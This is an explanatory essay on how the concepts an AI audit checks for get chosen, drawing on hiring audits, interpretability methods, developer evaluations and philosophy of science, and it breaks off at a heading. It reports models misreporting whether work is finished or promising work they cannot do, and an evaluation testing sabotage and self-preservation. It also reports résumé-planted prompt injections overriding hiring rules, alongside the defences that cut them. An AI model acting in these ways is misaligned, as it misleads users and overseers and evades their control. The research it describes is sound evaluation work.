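# Who chooses the concepts that AI model audits check for

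## What a concept vocabulary is and how audits use one

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination that ends in reported findings. Developers audit their own models, companies hire outside firms to do it, and regulators, journalists and academics audit systems they had no part in building. Every audit begins with a list of things to check, such as whether a hiring tool favours men over women or whether a chatbot insults its users. The findings depend heavily on that list, as an audit of a hiring system in Barcelona shows.

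Barcelona Activa, a city council agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to draw up shortlists. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The system looked fair when the audit compared only men and women. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Disparities appeared when the audit added non-binary candidates and combinations of sex and age. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates and 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295. They shortlisted women aged 46 to 55 at 0.77 times the rate of men the same age. Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, following US guidelines from 1978, although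 neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold.

The non-binary figure rests on only 285 records, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative. The reassuring figures also concern hiring and the troubling ones shortlisting, so the stage of the process changed along with the list. An invented example in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) isolates the effect of the list. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Each group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants who score above the overall median, divided by the share in the highest-scoring group. (If a tool selects people instead of scoring them, the auditor uses selection rates.) If the list holds only the two sexes, the lowest ratio is 0.82, which is above the 0.80 mark. With the same scores, adding race and ethnicity lowers it to 0.58, for white applicants,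 and crossing sex with race and ethnicity lowers it to 0.33, for Asian women. But only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, and three of them score above the median, so a longer list can also mean weaker evidence about each entry.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. The paper focuses on the access that auditors need and doesn't address what audits should test for. Someone has to decide that before an audit can start, by choosing concepts. A concept is a property that people can name and that an input, an output or a model's internal state may or may not have. For example, a résumé may come from a woman, or a reply may be insulting. An audit's concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts it checks for, with their definitions.

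### Three uses of a list

Both hiring examples compare outcomes between groups of people. The concepts describe the people, and the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to and what happened to them. That information can come from an organisation's records, as in Barcelona, or from an experiment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, generated candidate profiles from public labour-market data and gave them to 29 language models across 177 occupations. Models that developers had trained further to follow human norms and preferences selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. An audit that checked only race and gender would have missed the penalty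 for disabled candidates.

Sometimes the available data determine which concepts an audit can check for. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) could not measure bias by disability, age or religion because the only demographic data it had were self-reported gender and race or ethnicity.

An auditor can also score a model's outputs for particular behaviours, such as toxicity or deception. The concepts then describe what the model does. The auditor writes inputs that could elicit the behaviour, decides what counts as an instance, and reports how often it occurs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models this way on 210 résumés. They found little or no bias when they varied the names to suggest race, ethnicity or caste, so the models would have passed an audit that checked only for bias by name. But in side-by-side comparisons,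 the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model picked. Without safeguards, requests to override the hiring rules succeeded about 65% of the time when they came from staff with no authority to make them, and about 96% of the time when applicants had planted them in a résumé. Explicit permission rules and a clear separation between résumé text and instructions could cut those rates to 1% and below 6%, respectively.

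That clean result on names seems to conflict with the race effect that Wang and colleagues measured. The two teams tested different models, but they also meant different things by "race". Roy and colleagues signalled race through names, which only hint at it, while Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race outright. Someone who saw "race" on both lists, without the definitions, would expect the two audits to have checked the same thing.

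The third use of a list is to look for concepts inside the model, in its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. This requires more access than the other two uses. An auditor can compare outcomes from an employer's records, and can score behaviours by sending queries and reading the replies. Cen and Alur call this ability to query a model black-box access and consider it the minimum any auditor should have. To read activations, the auditor generally needs the model itself.

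### Finding a concept inside a model

The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen concept from a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a résumé-screening model registers an applicant's gender. The auditor collects résumés by women and résumés by men, runs each résumé $x$ through the model, and records its activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, one of the network's successive stages of computation. The auditor then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations. The classifier is usually linear: it computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$, and labels the applicant a woman when the sum is positive. The auditor tests it on résumés not used in training. High accuracy on these résumés means that the layer contains information about gender in a form that a linear classifier can use.

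The model may not use this information when it scores an applicant, and the probe may not be detecting gender. The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if the women's résumés list different occupations from the men's, it may be detecting occupation instead.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for testing whether a model uses a concept. Their main example is an image classifier that recognises zebras, and the concept is "striped". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at layer $l$, just as for a probe. The boundary between the two sets is a flat surface in activation space. The vector perpendicular to it that points towards the striped examples, $v_C^l$,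 is used as the direction of the concept $C$.

Next the analyst takes a picture of a zebra, moves its activations a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and checks whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the function that turns activations at layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is then the derivative of the output along the concept's direction:

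$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

A positive value means that slightly more "stripedness" in the activations raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the value is positive. If there are $N$ zebra pictures and $N_+$ of them have a positive value, then

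$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{N_+}{N}$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that stripes push towards "zebra" in nine zebra pictures out of ten. The score depends only on the sign of each value, so it measures how consistently the concept pushes but not how strongly. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

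The TCAV researchers tested their method on two widely used image classifiers. They found that the concept "female" mattered to the class "apron" and a racial concept mattered to the class "ping-pong ball", although neither network had gender or race among its class labels. To check the scores against a known answer, they trained networks on pictures with captions written into the image, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers also used photographs of chief executives as the examples for a concept and ranked pictures of stripes by the resulting direction. Pinstripes ranked highest, probably because executives wear suits. This result is a warning that the examples determine what a direction means, whatever name the analyst gives it.

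Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture, produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender. Locating directions for race and gender in the activations and neutralising them brought the gaps below 2.5% in every test. The list of concepts determined which biases were corrected as well as which were measured, so the correction did not target any penalty for disability.

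With probes and TCAV, the analyst looks for a concept in a network that somebody has already trained. The builder of a concept bottleneck model puts the list in from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded knee X-rays for arthritis in this way. One part of their model, $g$, takes an X-ray $x$ and predicts ten clinical concepts, among them bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The other part, $f$, receives only those ten predictions and computes the severity grade from them, so that

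$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Training requires X-rays that radiologists have labelled with both the concepts and the grade. The builder can train the two parts independently, train $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its predictions, or train both at once with a weight that balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the grade. When the model is in use, a radiologist who sees that it has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that entry, and the grade changes accordingly. The new grade shows what the model would have predicted without the mistake, but it doesn't show how a bone spur affects a knee.

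Working through the list made little difference to accuracy. On the X-rays, the better bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a second task, telling 200 bird species apart using 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% of species wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the ordinary networks. These recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did, getting 9.3% of bird attributes wrong against about 3%. This gives auditors a reason not to make too much of a failed probe, since the network may get the right answer without having learned the concept in a form that the probe can detect.

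*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) surveys later, less strict designs. Some convert an already trained network using a small set of labelled examples, and some add a side channel for information that the concepts cannot express. Even without a side channel, a concept's score may carry information beyond the concept itself, a problem that researchers call leakage.

### Testing for a concept and searching for one

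All of these methods start with a named concept that somebody has decided matters, such as gender or bone spurs, and return an answer about that concept. In unsupervised concept discovery, a program first extracts recurring patterns from a model or its data, and people then try to name them. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary.

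With a sound test for gender, an auditor can tell whether gender affected the output under the conditions of the test. A search only gives the auditor the patterns it turns up. The model may rely on gender even if the search finds no pattern resembling it, and whoever names an unfamiliar pattern will draw on concepts they already have. Kim and colleagues acknowledged a corresponding limit in testing, which is that a translation into human concepts will unavoidably leave some of those concepts out. An audit therefore needs tests to address a known concern, and a search as well if it has to guard against surprises.

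### The steps in order

An auditor who treats the list as part of the work, and not as something given, proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Find who set the list. In Barcelona the conditions of the funding confined the audit to bias and fairness, one of twelve categories of risk in the auditing firm's own taxonomy.
2. Settle the purpose of the audit and the values behind it. For New York's hiring audits, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, added criteria on governance and risk assessment to the comparison of groups that the law requires, because they held a broader view of what managing bias involves.
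3. Define the categories, including who assigns people to them and what happens to people whom nobody has assigned. In Barcelona 24% of the records lacked gender.
4. Build a test for each concept. This means choosing among the three uses, and writing down what result would count as a finding before looking at the data.
5. Measure the gap between the list and whatever else determines the output. Researchers call the share that a list captures its completeness. A gap can also lie in the data: Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the Barcelona records, though they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. No impact ratio exists for a group without members, and only a comparison with official statistics brought the absence to light.
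6. Search beyond the list for patterns that nobody thought to name, and build tests for any that seem to matter.
7. Report the findings together with the vocabulary: the concepts and their definitions, those that the auditor dropped, and the reason in each case. Galdón-Clavell does this for the funding restriction, on the ground that it affected what the audit was able to find.

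## Finding out who set the list

In Barcelona, a funder's conditions narrowed the list of concepts before the auditor began work. A list can also come from several sources. For example, the groups may come from a statute, the labels from an old dataset, and the test questions from a language model. Each kind of source makes some problems easier to notice than others and leaves signs in the finished audit.

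| Chooser | What they can see | What shapes the choice | What tends to go missing | Sign in a finished audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Disputes and existing discrimination law | The need for a duty that officials can enforce | Uses and groups the statute doesn't name | The list stops where the statute stops |
| Developers | How their own models fail in real use | What they can fix and track between releases | Harm to people who aren't users | Categories with in-house names |
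| Makers of reused datasets | What annotators could label at the time | The dataset's original purpose | Whatever that purpose didn't need | "For comparability with prior work" |
| Language models | Patterns in their training data | The prompt and the scoring rule | Properties that don't tell examples apart | A different model would give a different list |
| Domain experts | Distinctions their field already makes | Professional standards | Experiences they haven't had | Technical terms |
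| People affected | Harm as it happens in use | The wish for recognition and remedy | Communities not in the room, and patterns visible only in statistics | Categories that general safety tests lack |

### Lawmakers and developers

Lawmakers choose concepts when they decide which systems need an audit and what it must measure. New York City's law does this for certain hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including some in education and employment. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, point out that such settings cover only a narrow part of the decisions AI agents now make for people. A company that audits only to comply has little reason to look further, and its auditors may not push it to. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of audits by search engine users, argues that a market of expert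 auditors may reward those who don't challenge the status quo.

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can read real conversations with their models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories that OpenAI tracks. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as self-harm, extremism and biological risk. The other eight concern misbehaviour by the model, such as claiming real-world experiences or misrepresenting whether work is finished. One of these, "calculator hacking", is OpenAI's name for a habit GPT-5.1 Thinking picked up, in which it called its search tool as if it were a calculator. An outsider probably wouldn't have thought to look for that. But none of the 19 categories covers differences in how a model treats different groups of people, so an audit limited to them would miss gaps like those Wang and colleagues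 found in hiring.

Sheahan and Carroll don't explain why OpenAI tracks these 19 categories. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) partly answers this by describing how the company looks for problems it doesn't yet test for. Language models read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and pick out those in which the user's mood worsens. They then judge whether ChatGPT caused this and group the results into themes. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. In one, the model ended almost every message with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. In another, it promised background work that it could not do, a failure that also appears among the 19.

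This method depends on someone in the conversation reacting. One user wanted help with a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The target of a scam isn't part of the conversation, so their reaction doesn't appear in it.

Developers also disagree about where the boundaries lie. For this reason, Sheahan and Carroll set aside OpenAI's categories when they compared 15 models from four companies, and instead asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. The choice of concepts therefore depended on one company's model, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

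Anthropic, another developer, has published tools that let researchers choose which behaviour to test. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which language models write the scenarios, play the user and score the results. Its benchmark covers four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, self-preservation, and a model's bias towards itself. A Claude model was the evaluator, and Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, though two of them scored badly on self-preservation. Nothing suggests that the researchers picked behaviours to suit Anthropic's models, but a reader would need to know which other behaviours they considered to rule that out.

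*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that most pre-release evaluations cover too little and don't represent real use. When Anthropic's researchers released *Petri* in 2025, they similarly said that anyone who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Petri uses an AI agent to probe another model across many scenarios. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version on Sonnet 4.5. An outside auditor can write new instructions for such a tool, but one who reuses the developer's instructions and scoring categories also adopts the developer's list.

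### Lists that come with a dataset

Researchers often take their concepts from a dataset that somebody else made for another purpose. The bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' experiment came from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that crowd workers had described under 28 headings such as wing colour and bill shape. CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, comes with 40 labels, including "big nose" and "bags under eyes".

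Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, used both datasets to study a concept bottleneck model whose users can pick a few concepts from the list without retraining it. They also wrote an algorithm that does the picking. From the full set $Z$ it looks for the $k$ concepts that reveal most about the answer $Y$, here the bird's species:

$$\max_{C \subset Z,\ |C| = k} I(Y; C)$$

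The mutual information $I(Y; C)$ is how much knowing the concepts in $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It scores the set as a whole, so if belly colour and wing colour usually match, adding belly colour to a set that already includes wing colour raises the score only a little. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the best version of the algorithm starts with all 28 concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. With six concepts per image, it identified 76.1% of birds correctly, compared with 75.3% with all 28.

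The researchers then asked 30 US participants to do the same job. Each participant looked at 30 photographs and ticked the concepts they thought relevant to identifying the species, which gave 900 selections. When several people saw the same bird, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. The model did worse with these selections than with the same number of concepts picked at random. People favoured general properties such as shape and bill length. They rarely picked nape colour or under-tail colour, and some had trouble understanding such terms.

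The experiment suggests that a list drawn up by one person depends a good deal on that person, and that people skip terms they don't understand. It doesn't show that people choose badly for audits, because the participants were not bird experts and the test measured what was informative to the model, not to a person. An auditor also has reasons to choose a concept that predicts little. Gender, for example, may add almost nothing to a hiring model's accuracy and still be the concept that an audit most needs. Participants also couldn't add a 29th concept, because the makers of the dataset had fixed the list in advance.

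### Lists that a language model proposes

A language model can write the list from scratch. Earlier methods give it the names of the classes, such as bird species, and ask for their typical features, which works only if somebody has already fixed the classes. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, did without class names. Their generator, a model that handles both images and text, writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image. A second model, CLIP, turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared, and scores each description $c$ of an image $x$ against a batch $B$ of images:

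$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x / \tau)}{\sum_{x' \in B} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'} / \tau)}$$

Here $t_c$ is the vector for the description, $v_x$ is the vector for the image, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. A description scores well if it fits its own image better than it fits the other images. Training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring descriptions, and the cycle runs ten times.

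Classifiers built on the resulting concepts beat the best of four earlier methods on all eight datasets, by an average of 7.37 percentage points. In photographs of skin lesions, the concepts revealed coloured calibration patches that tended to appear next to benign lesions. A dermatologist listing the signs of cancer would have had no reason to mention these patches. A classifier that had learned this shortcut made patch-induced errors on 74.9% of malignant images. The rate fell to 59.9% when the researchers removed the affected training images and retrained the classifier.

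The scoring rule also gives a low score to any property that nearly every image shares, however much it matters, because that property doesn't help tell the images apart. If every photograph in a medical collection showed light skin, "light skin" would score poorly, and nobody would learn from the list that the collection had no photographs of darker skin.

Results also depend on which model writes the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political scenarios for Bloom, all to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more scenarios with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

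Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, object that using an outside language model to choose concepts brings back the problem of trust that concepts were supposed to solve. Their program searches Wikipedia's category graph and keeps the categories on which a sample of texts varies most. It needs no hand-picked list, but Wikipedia's editors have already decided which categories exist. The program may also miss a concept that matters in only a few of the texts, because it varies too little across the sample.

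### Experts and the people affected

Domain experts supply distinctions their field has found useful, like the bone spurs and joint spaces in Koh and colleagues' arthritis model, but they may overlook harms they have never experienced. At Microsoft, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tried to combine expert knowledge with lived experience in *DisaBench*, a test for disability-related harms. Red-teaming specialists, who deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, worked with disabled people, more than 100 of whom took part in five workshops. Further sessions produced twelve categories, each of which had to be observable in models' outputs. The disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they did not find meaningful, however easy it was to measure.

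The list includes pity, erasure and "digital strain", which is output so long or inconsistently formatted that it overloads some readers. Annotators with first-hand experience of disability labelled 525 responses from three models. The researchers then ran two standard classifiers on them, one for content moderation and one for hate speech, which flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful responses. The classifiers were designed to detect other kinds of harm. Advice to a blind person to touch a hot pan to check on an egg, for example, is dangerous but not hateful.

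When two annotators disagreed, a fifth person with red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability decided. This person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. That fits the idea that experts miss things, but the evidence is one person's judgement of 143 disputed responses. The annotators agreed about pity only slightly more often than chance. The workshops recruited through an employee network, so they probably missed people without jobs, and the core team had no first-hand experience of deafness. Kim, Tanase and Mallon also concede that working for a developer may give them a motive to define harms that the company can fix.

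Affected people can take part in an audit without choosing its concepts. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, gave 16 queer participants at a conference 30 minutes to look for harms in four types of AI system. The organisers, from the group Queer in AI, chose the systems and supplied the categories of harm (content, conduct, contact and contract), which came from research on risks to children online. The participants who examined image moderation still challenged a concept that is taken for granted in an ordinary accuracy test, asking who had defined "sexually explicit" and by whose norms. All four groups traced harms to how developers define the problem and collect data, though the shared worksheets may have led them to do so, as Pranav and colleagues note. The researchers ran no conventional audit for comparison, so they cannot say whether one would have missed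 these harms.

Some projects give communities more control. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Hamna, Lalani and colleagues worked with civil-society organisations and community members in India on a test for health chatbots. Community feedback influenced what the test covers, how the team built it and how it scores answers. *MonitrLLM* (2026) proposes a system organised around a community's own questions and accounts of success and failure. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes designing audit tools with educators in Hawai‘i to address the harms that particular communities experience, which few existing tools do.

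First-hand experience also has a limit. A non-binary job seeker in Barcelona could know they had been left off a shortlist, but not that this happened to non-binary candidates far more often than to men. Finding that out took records on thousands of people and an auditor who decided to count how often each group was left off.

### What a crowd chose, and what it couldn't

Alexander and colleagues asked members of the general public which biases deserve attention. To gather biases outside the usual settings, they used the American Time Use Survey, an official classification of daily life with 17 domains and 465 activities. They excluded 114 activities, mostly catch-all entries, and paired 268 of the rest with each of three demographic dimensions (race, gender identity and political ideology), making 804 pairings.

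For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote an everyday scenario with two reasonable actions, under instructions not to hint at the dimension being tested. The same model then played 20 fictional people from each group, and each of them chose an action. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose a given action, the disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest shares:

$$\mathrm{DPD} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g$$

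The researchers kept scenarios with a statistically significant disparity and let the model try up to three times to produce one. They removed 26 scenarios that revealed the dimension and three that were incoherent, which left 506 cases, with some in every domain. At a government office, 18 of 20 non-binary characters waited for an enclosed window instead of using an open desk, compared with seven of 20 men. Only five of 20 very conservative characters filled in a census form online, while all the characters in the other groups did. Because the procedure searched for disparities and tried again when it found none, the total doesn't show how common they are. However, they don't seem specific to GPT-5.4. On 306 of the cases, two other models ordered the groups the same way more than 90% of the time.

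Those 306 cases, six for each combination of domain and dimension, went to 500 US adults. Participants saw two at a time and picked the one that should have priority for a bias review, making 8,010 choices in all. The researchers estimated a priority $\beta_i$ for each case with a Bradley–Terry model, in which case $i$ beats case $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

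Individuals agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Their combined choices still gave 36 cases clearly higher priority and 34 clearly lower, where random choices would have produced about 17.

The size of a disparity had little to do with it. Three cases had the same disparity, 0.65:

- In a waiting room before a job interview, 13 of 20 Pacific Islander characters joined the other applicants' conversation, and no white or Asian character did. This case ranked first.
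- With a stranger at the door, 16 of 20 women set off an outdoor siren, and three of 20 men did. It ranked 29th.
- At a fishing tournament, 17 of 20 Native American characters went to the visitors' tent first, and four of 20 Hispanic characters did. It ranked 278th.

Larger disparities received higher priority only for political ideology, and the correlation was modest (0.26). The correlations for race and gender identity were close to zero (0.04 and 0.06). The domain of activity explained 6.4% of the variation in priority. Higher stakes mattered more, as did whether every member of a group made the same choice.

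Participants' written explanations suggest why. Many read a disparity as a claim about real people, then asked whether the group's identity was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether the pattern matched their expectations. Several objected to race playing any part, and on that view a small gap is as wrong as a large one. Participants more often found political differences understandable, so the size of the gap could become the reason for concern. The study's design may also have contributed, because participants knew that every disparity was statistically significant, and the screening had already removed the small ones, leaving less variation in size to affect priorities.

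The same reasoning led participants to accept some stereotypes. One participant objected that the siren case made women look fearful, while another thought it fitting that a woman would use the siren. A third doubted the finding that male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, saying that women are more attentive to children. In 13 of the 451 explanations, people used a stereotype to defend a disparity, and in nine they rejected a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype. These counts are small, and only 88 participants wrote the explanations. But gender identity cases received the lowest priority overall, and participants often found it believable that non-binary people would seek privacy. A case in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones ranked 276th.

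Participants could rank cases but not create them. The researchers kept the three dimensions from an earlier study so that results would be comparable, which left out disability, age and religion. Government statisticians wrote the list of activities, and the researchers dropped its "personal/private" entry as too sensitive. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, so they may reflect its own associations with each dimension. Participants had to choose one of the two cases every time, so they could not answer that neither mattered. They also could not propose a bias that nobody had shown them.

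Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including the communities that the cases portray, and keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking. That could change which of the 306 cases rank highest, but it would not add a case about disability, because the researchers chose the dimensions before recruiting anyone.

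## Whether the choice of concepts can be free of values

DisaBench and the public's ranking of biases both showed that people bring their values to choosing an audit's concepts. Someone could accept this and still think the audit's findings are neutral. An auditor may test whether a model treats races differently out of a commitment to equality, but the answer looks like a matter of fact that the auditor's politics shouldn't affect.

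Philosophers call the general form of this view the value-free ideal. If it is right, a reader needs to think about values only when asking what an audit left out. Otherwise, values also affect what the findings mean and when to accept them.

### What the ideal permits and forbids

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values may guide which questions scientists ask, but not which answers they accept. As Schurz recounts in *Hypothetical value judgements*, the sociologist Max Weber defended value neutrality in the 1910s against German professors who wanted social scientists to proclaim value judgements from the lectern. Recent discussion mostly starts from the philosopher Heather Douglas's formulation, which Elliott quotes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, that the evaluation and acceptance of results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical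 values". Scientists may still rely on epistemic values, such as explanatory power, which are supposed to help them find the truth. Because the ideal concerns what scientists ought to do, examples of scientists who fall short don't refute it.

In *Sisyphean science*, Menon and Stegenga (2023) offer a more precise test. The test is to keep the evidence fixed, replace one set of values that people actually hold with another, and see whether the new conclusion is incompatible with the old one. They call a place where this happens a bifurcation point. They accept that science may never eliminate all bifurcation points, but argue that it should try to have fewer.

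Suppose two auditors receive the same records from a hiring model but write different reports, because one cares most about race and the other about disability. The value-free ideal allows this, because both reports can be true. It doesn't allow the auditors to disagree about whether the records show that the model discriminates by race only because their politics differ.

Dressel's *Inductive risk* gives two good reasons to want a rule that keeps values out. The first is that it guards against wishful thinking, since a developer's wish for its model to be safe is no evidence that it is. The second is that people rely on science to make their own decisions, and a scientist who builds moral assumptions into the results narrows their options without their consent. An auditor who builds a personal view of fairness into the word "fair" without saying so does the same to the people who read the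 audit.

Elliott reports, as does Brown in *For Values in Science*, that most philosophers who specialise in the subject nevertheless reject the ideal. New defences keep appearing, though. David Ludwig makes the argument most relevant to a list of concepts.

### Ludwig's argument

Biologists can agree about the animals in a zoo and still disagree about how many species it has, because they use different concepts of species. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, supposes that San Diego Zoo has Bengal and Sumatran tigers. Under the biological species concept, two populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. These tigers can, so the zoo has one tiger species. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group that biologists can tell apart and that shares a pattern of ancestry and descent. Bengal and Sumatran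 tigers are different groups in this sense, so the zoo has two.

Ludwig calls the decision between such schemes an ontological choice, meaning a choice about which kinds of things to recognise. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The truth of many scientific statements depends on ontological choices.
2. Those choices often depend on non-epistemic values, such as moral and political ones.
3. So the truth of many scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values.
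4. If that is so, nobody can assess those statements independently of such values, and we should reject the value-free ideal.

A defender of the ideal could accept the first step but resist the second, arguing that biologists may choose whichever scheme explains more and that explanatory power is an epistemic value. Ludwig replies that people first have to decide what is worth explaining. For example, the biological species concept separates two kinds of mosquito that look alike, which helped explain where malaria occurred in Europe. Biologists count that as an impressive success partly because people care about human disease.

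Values can also affect the choice more directly. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish found only in part of one river. Recognising it as a distinct species would put it on the US list of endangered species and trigger conservation measures that local industry opposed. The dispute lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 mandated protection. In another of Ludwig's examples, an experiment found that describing genetic diseases in terms of race rather than geography in biology textbooks made students more likely to believe that genes explain differences between races in traits such as academic ability. Ludwig considers this kind of risk a legitimate reason to avoid a biological account of race, provided that there is no single correct way to divide up human populations.

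### "This model does not treat races differently"

Ludwig doesn't discuss AI, but the argument applies easily to an audit. A hiring model might select 30 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Asian applicants. The impact ratio is 1, and an auditor reports that the model does not treat races differently. A second auditor divides the Asian applicants into two groups of 50. The model selected 21 of the East Asian applicants (42%) and nine of the South Asian applicants (18%). The impact ratio is now 0.43, so this auditor reports a large racial disparity.

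Both auditors have done the arithmetic correctly on the same records. Records on another 10,000 applicants would make the rates more precise, but wouldn't settle whether a gap between South and East Asian applicants is a gap between races. To settle that, the auditors need a reason to draw the racial categories one way rather than another. One might point out that employers in this labour market often turn away South Asian applicants in particular. That is a factual claim, but it supports the finer categories only if the audit is meant to protect people from such treatment.

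The auditor must choose what "treat differently" means as well. It could mean that selection rates differ, or that changing only an applicant's race would change the decision. One can be true without the other. If one group has better qualifications and the model marks that group down, the two effects may cancel out and leave equal selection rates. The auditor also has to decide what indicates an applicant's race, and the tests by Roy and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues differed on this.

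So the sentence is true on some readings and false on others, and the choice between readings depends partly on what the audit is for. But the model selected nine South Asian applicants instead of 21 regardless of the auditor's values, so a defender of the ideal could still respond.

### Can an auditor just state the definition?

The tiger expert could report that there is one species under the first definition and two under the second. Likewise, the auditor could report that selection rates were equal when all Asian applicants were counted as one group, and unequal when they were split into two. Anyone can check these statements, whatever their politics.

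Menon and Stegenga give the most careful version of this reply. Suppose one researcher measures absolute poverty, the inability to afford a certain set of goods, and another measures relative poverty, a low position in the distribution of income. Their values led them to choose different measures, and they report different trends. The reports contradict each other only if both researchers claim to describe the same thing, poverty. If they treat absolute and relative poverty as separate concepts, there is no bifurcation point, and their values have influenced only which question each one asked.

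Ludwig grants that there is some truth in this and that scientists can often leave such a choice open, but they can't leave every choice open. Researchers who want to know how common domestic violence is must decide what counts as domestic violence before they collect any data, including whether it must be physical and which relationships are domestic. They could report results under several definitions, but there are far more possible definitions than anyone could use, and each contains further terms, such as "intimate partner", that also need defining. Elliott makes a similar point about economists. They can state exactly how they define gross domestic product, but choosing it over the UN's Human Development Index still reflects a view of what matters.

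Menon and Stegenga could accept all this and reply that these decisions are part of choosing a question, where the ideal allows values. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, considers a similar compromise, in which science must be free of values only once researchers have a well-defined hypothesis to test. Lewens then uses a case from conservation biology to argue that researchers in some sciences have to work out which concepts are best, so moral reasoning about definitions is part of their research.

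The conditional reply works for auditors writing up their findings. People with opposed values can check and accept the claim that "selection rates for these five groups, identified by self-report, differed by less than 2%." But the list of groups still isn't neutral, because someone chose it. The reply also fails when people leave out the definitions. If a company announces that an audit found "no racial bias" and a critic replies that the model is biased against South Asians, both claim to be talking about racial bias in general, which is a bifurcation point by Menon and Stegenga's own test.

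### Does one set of categories match the world best?

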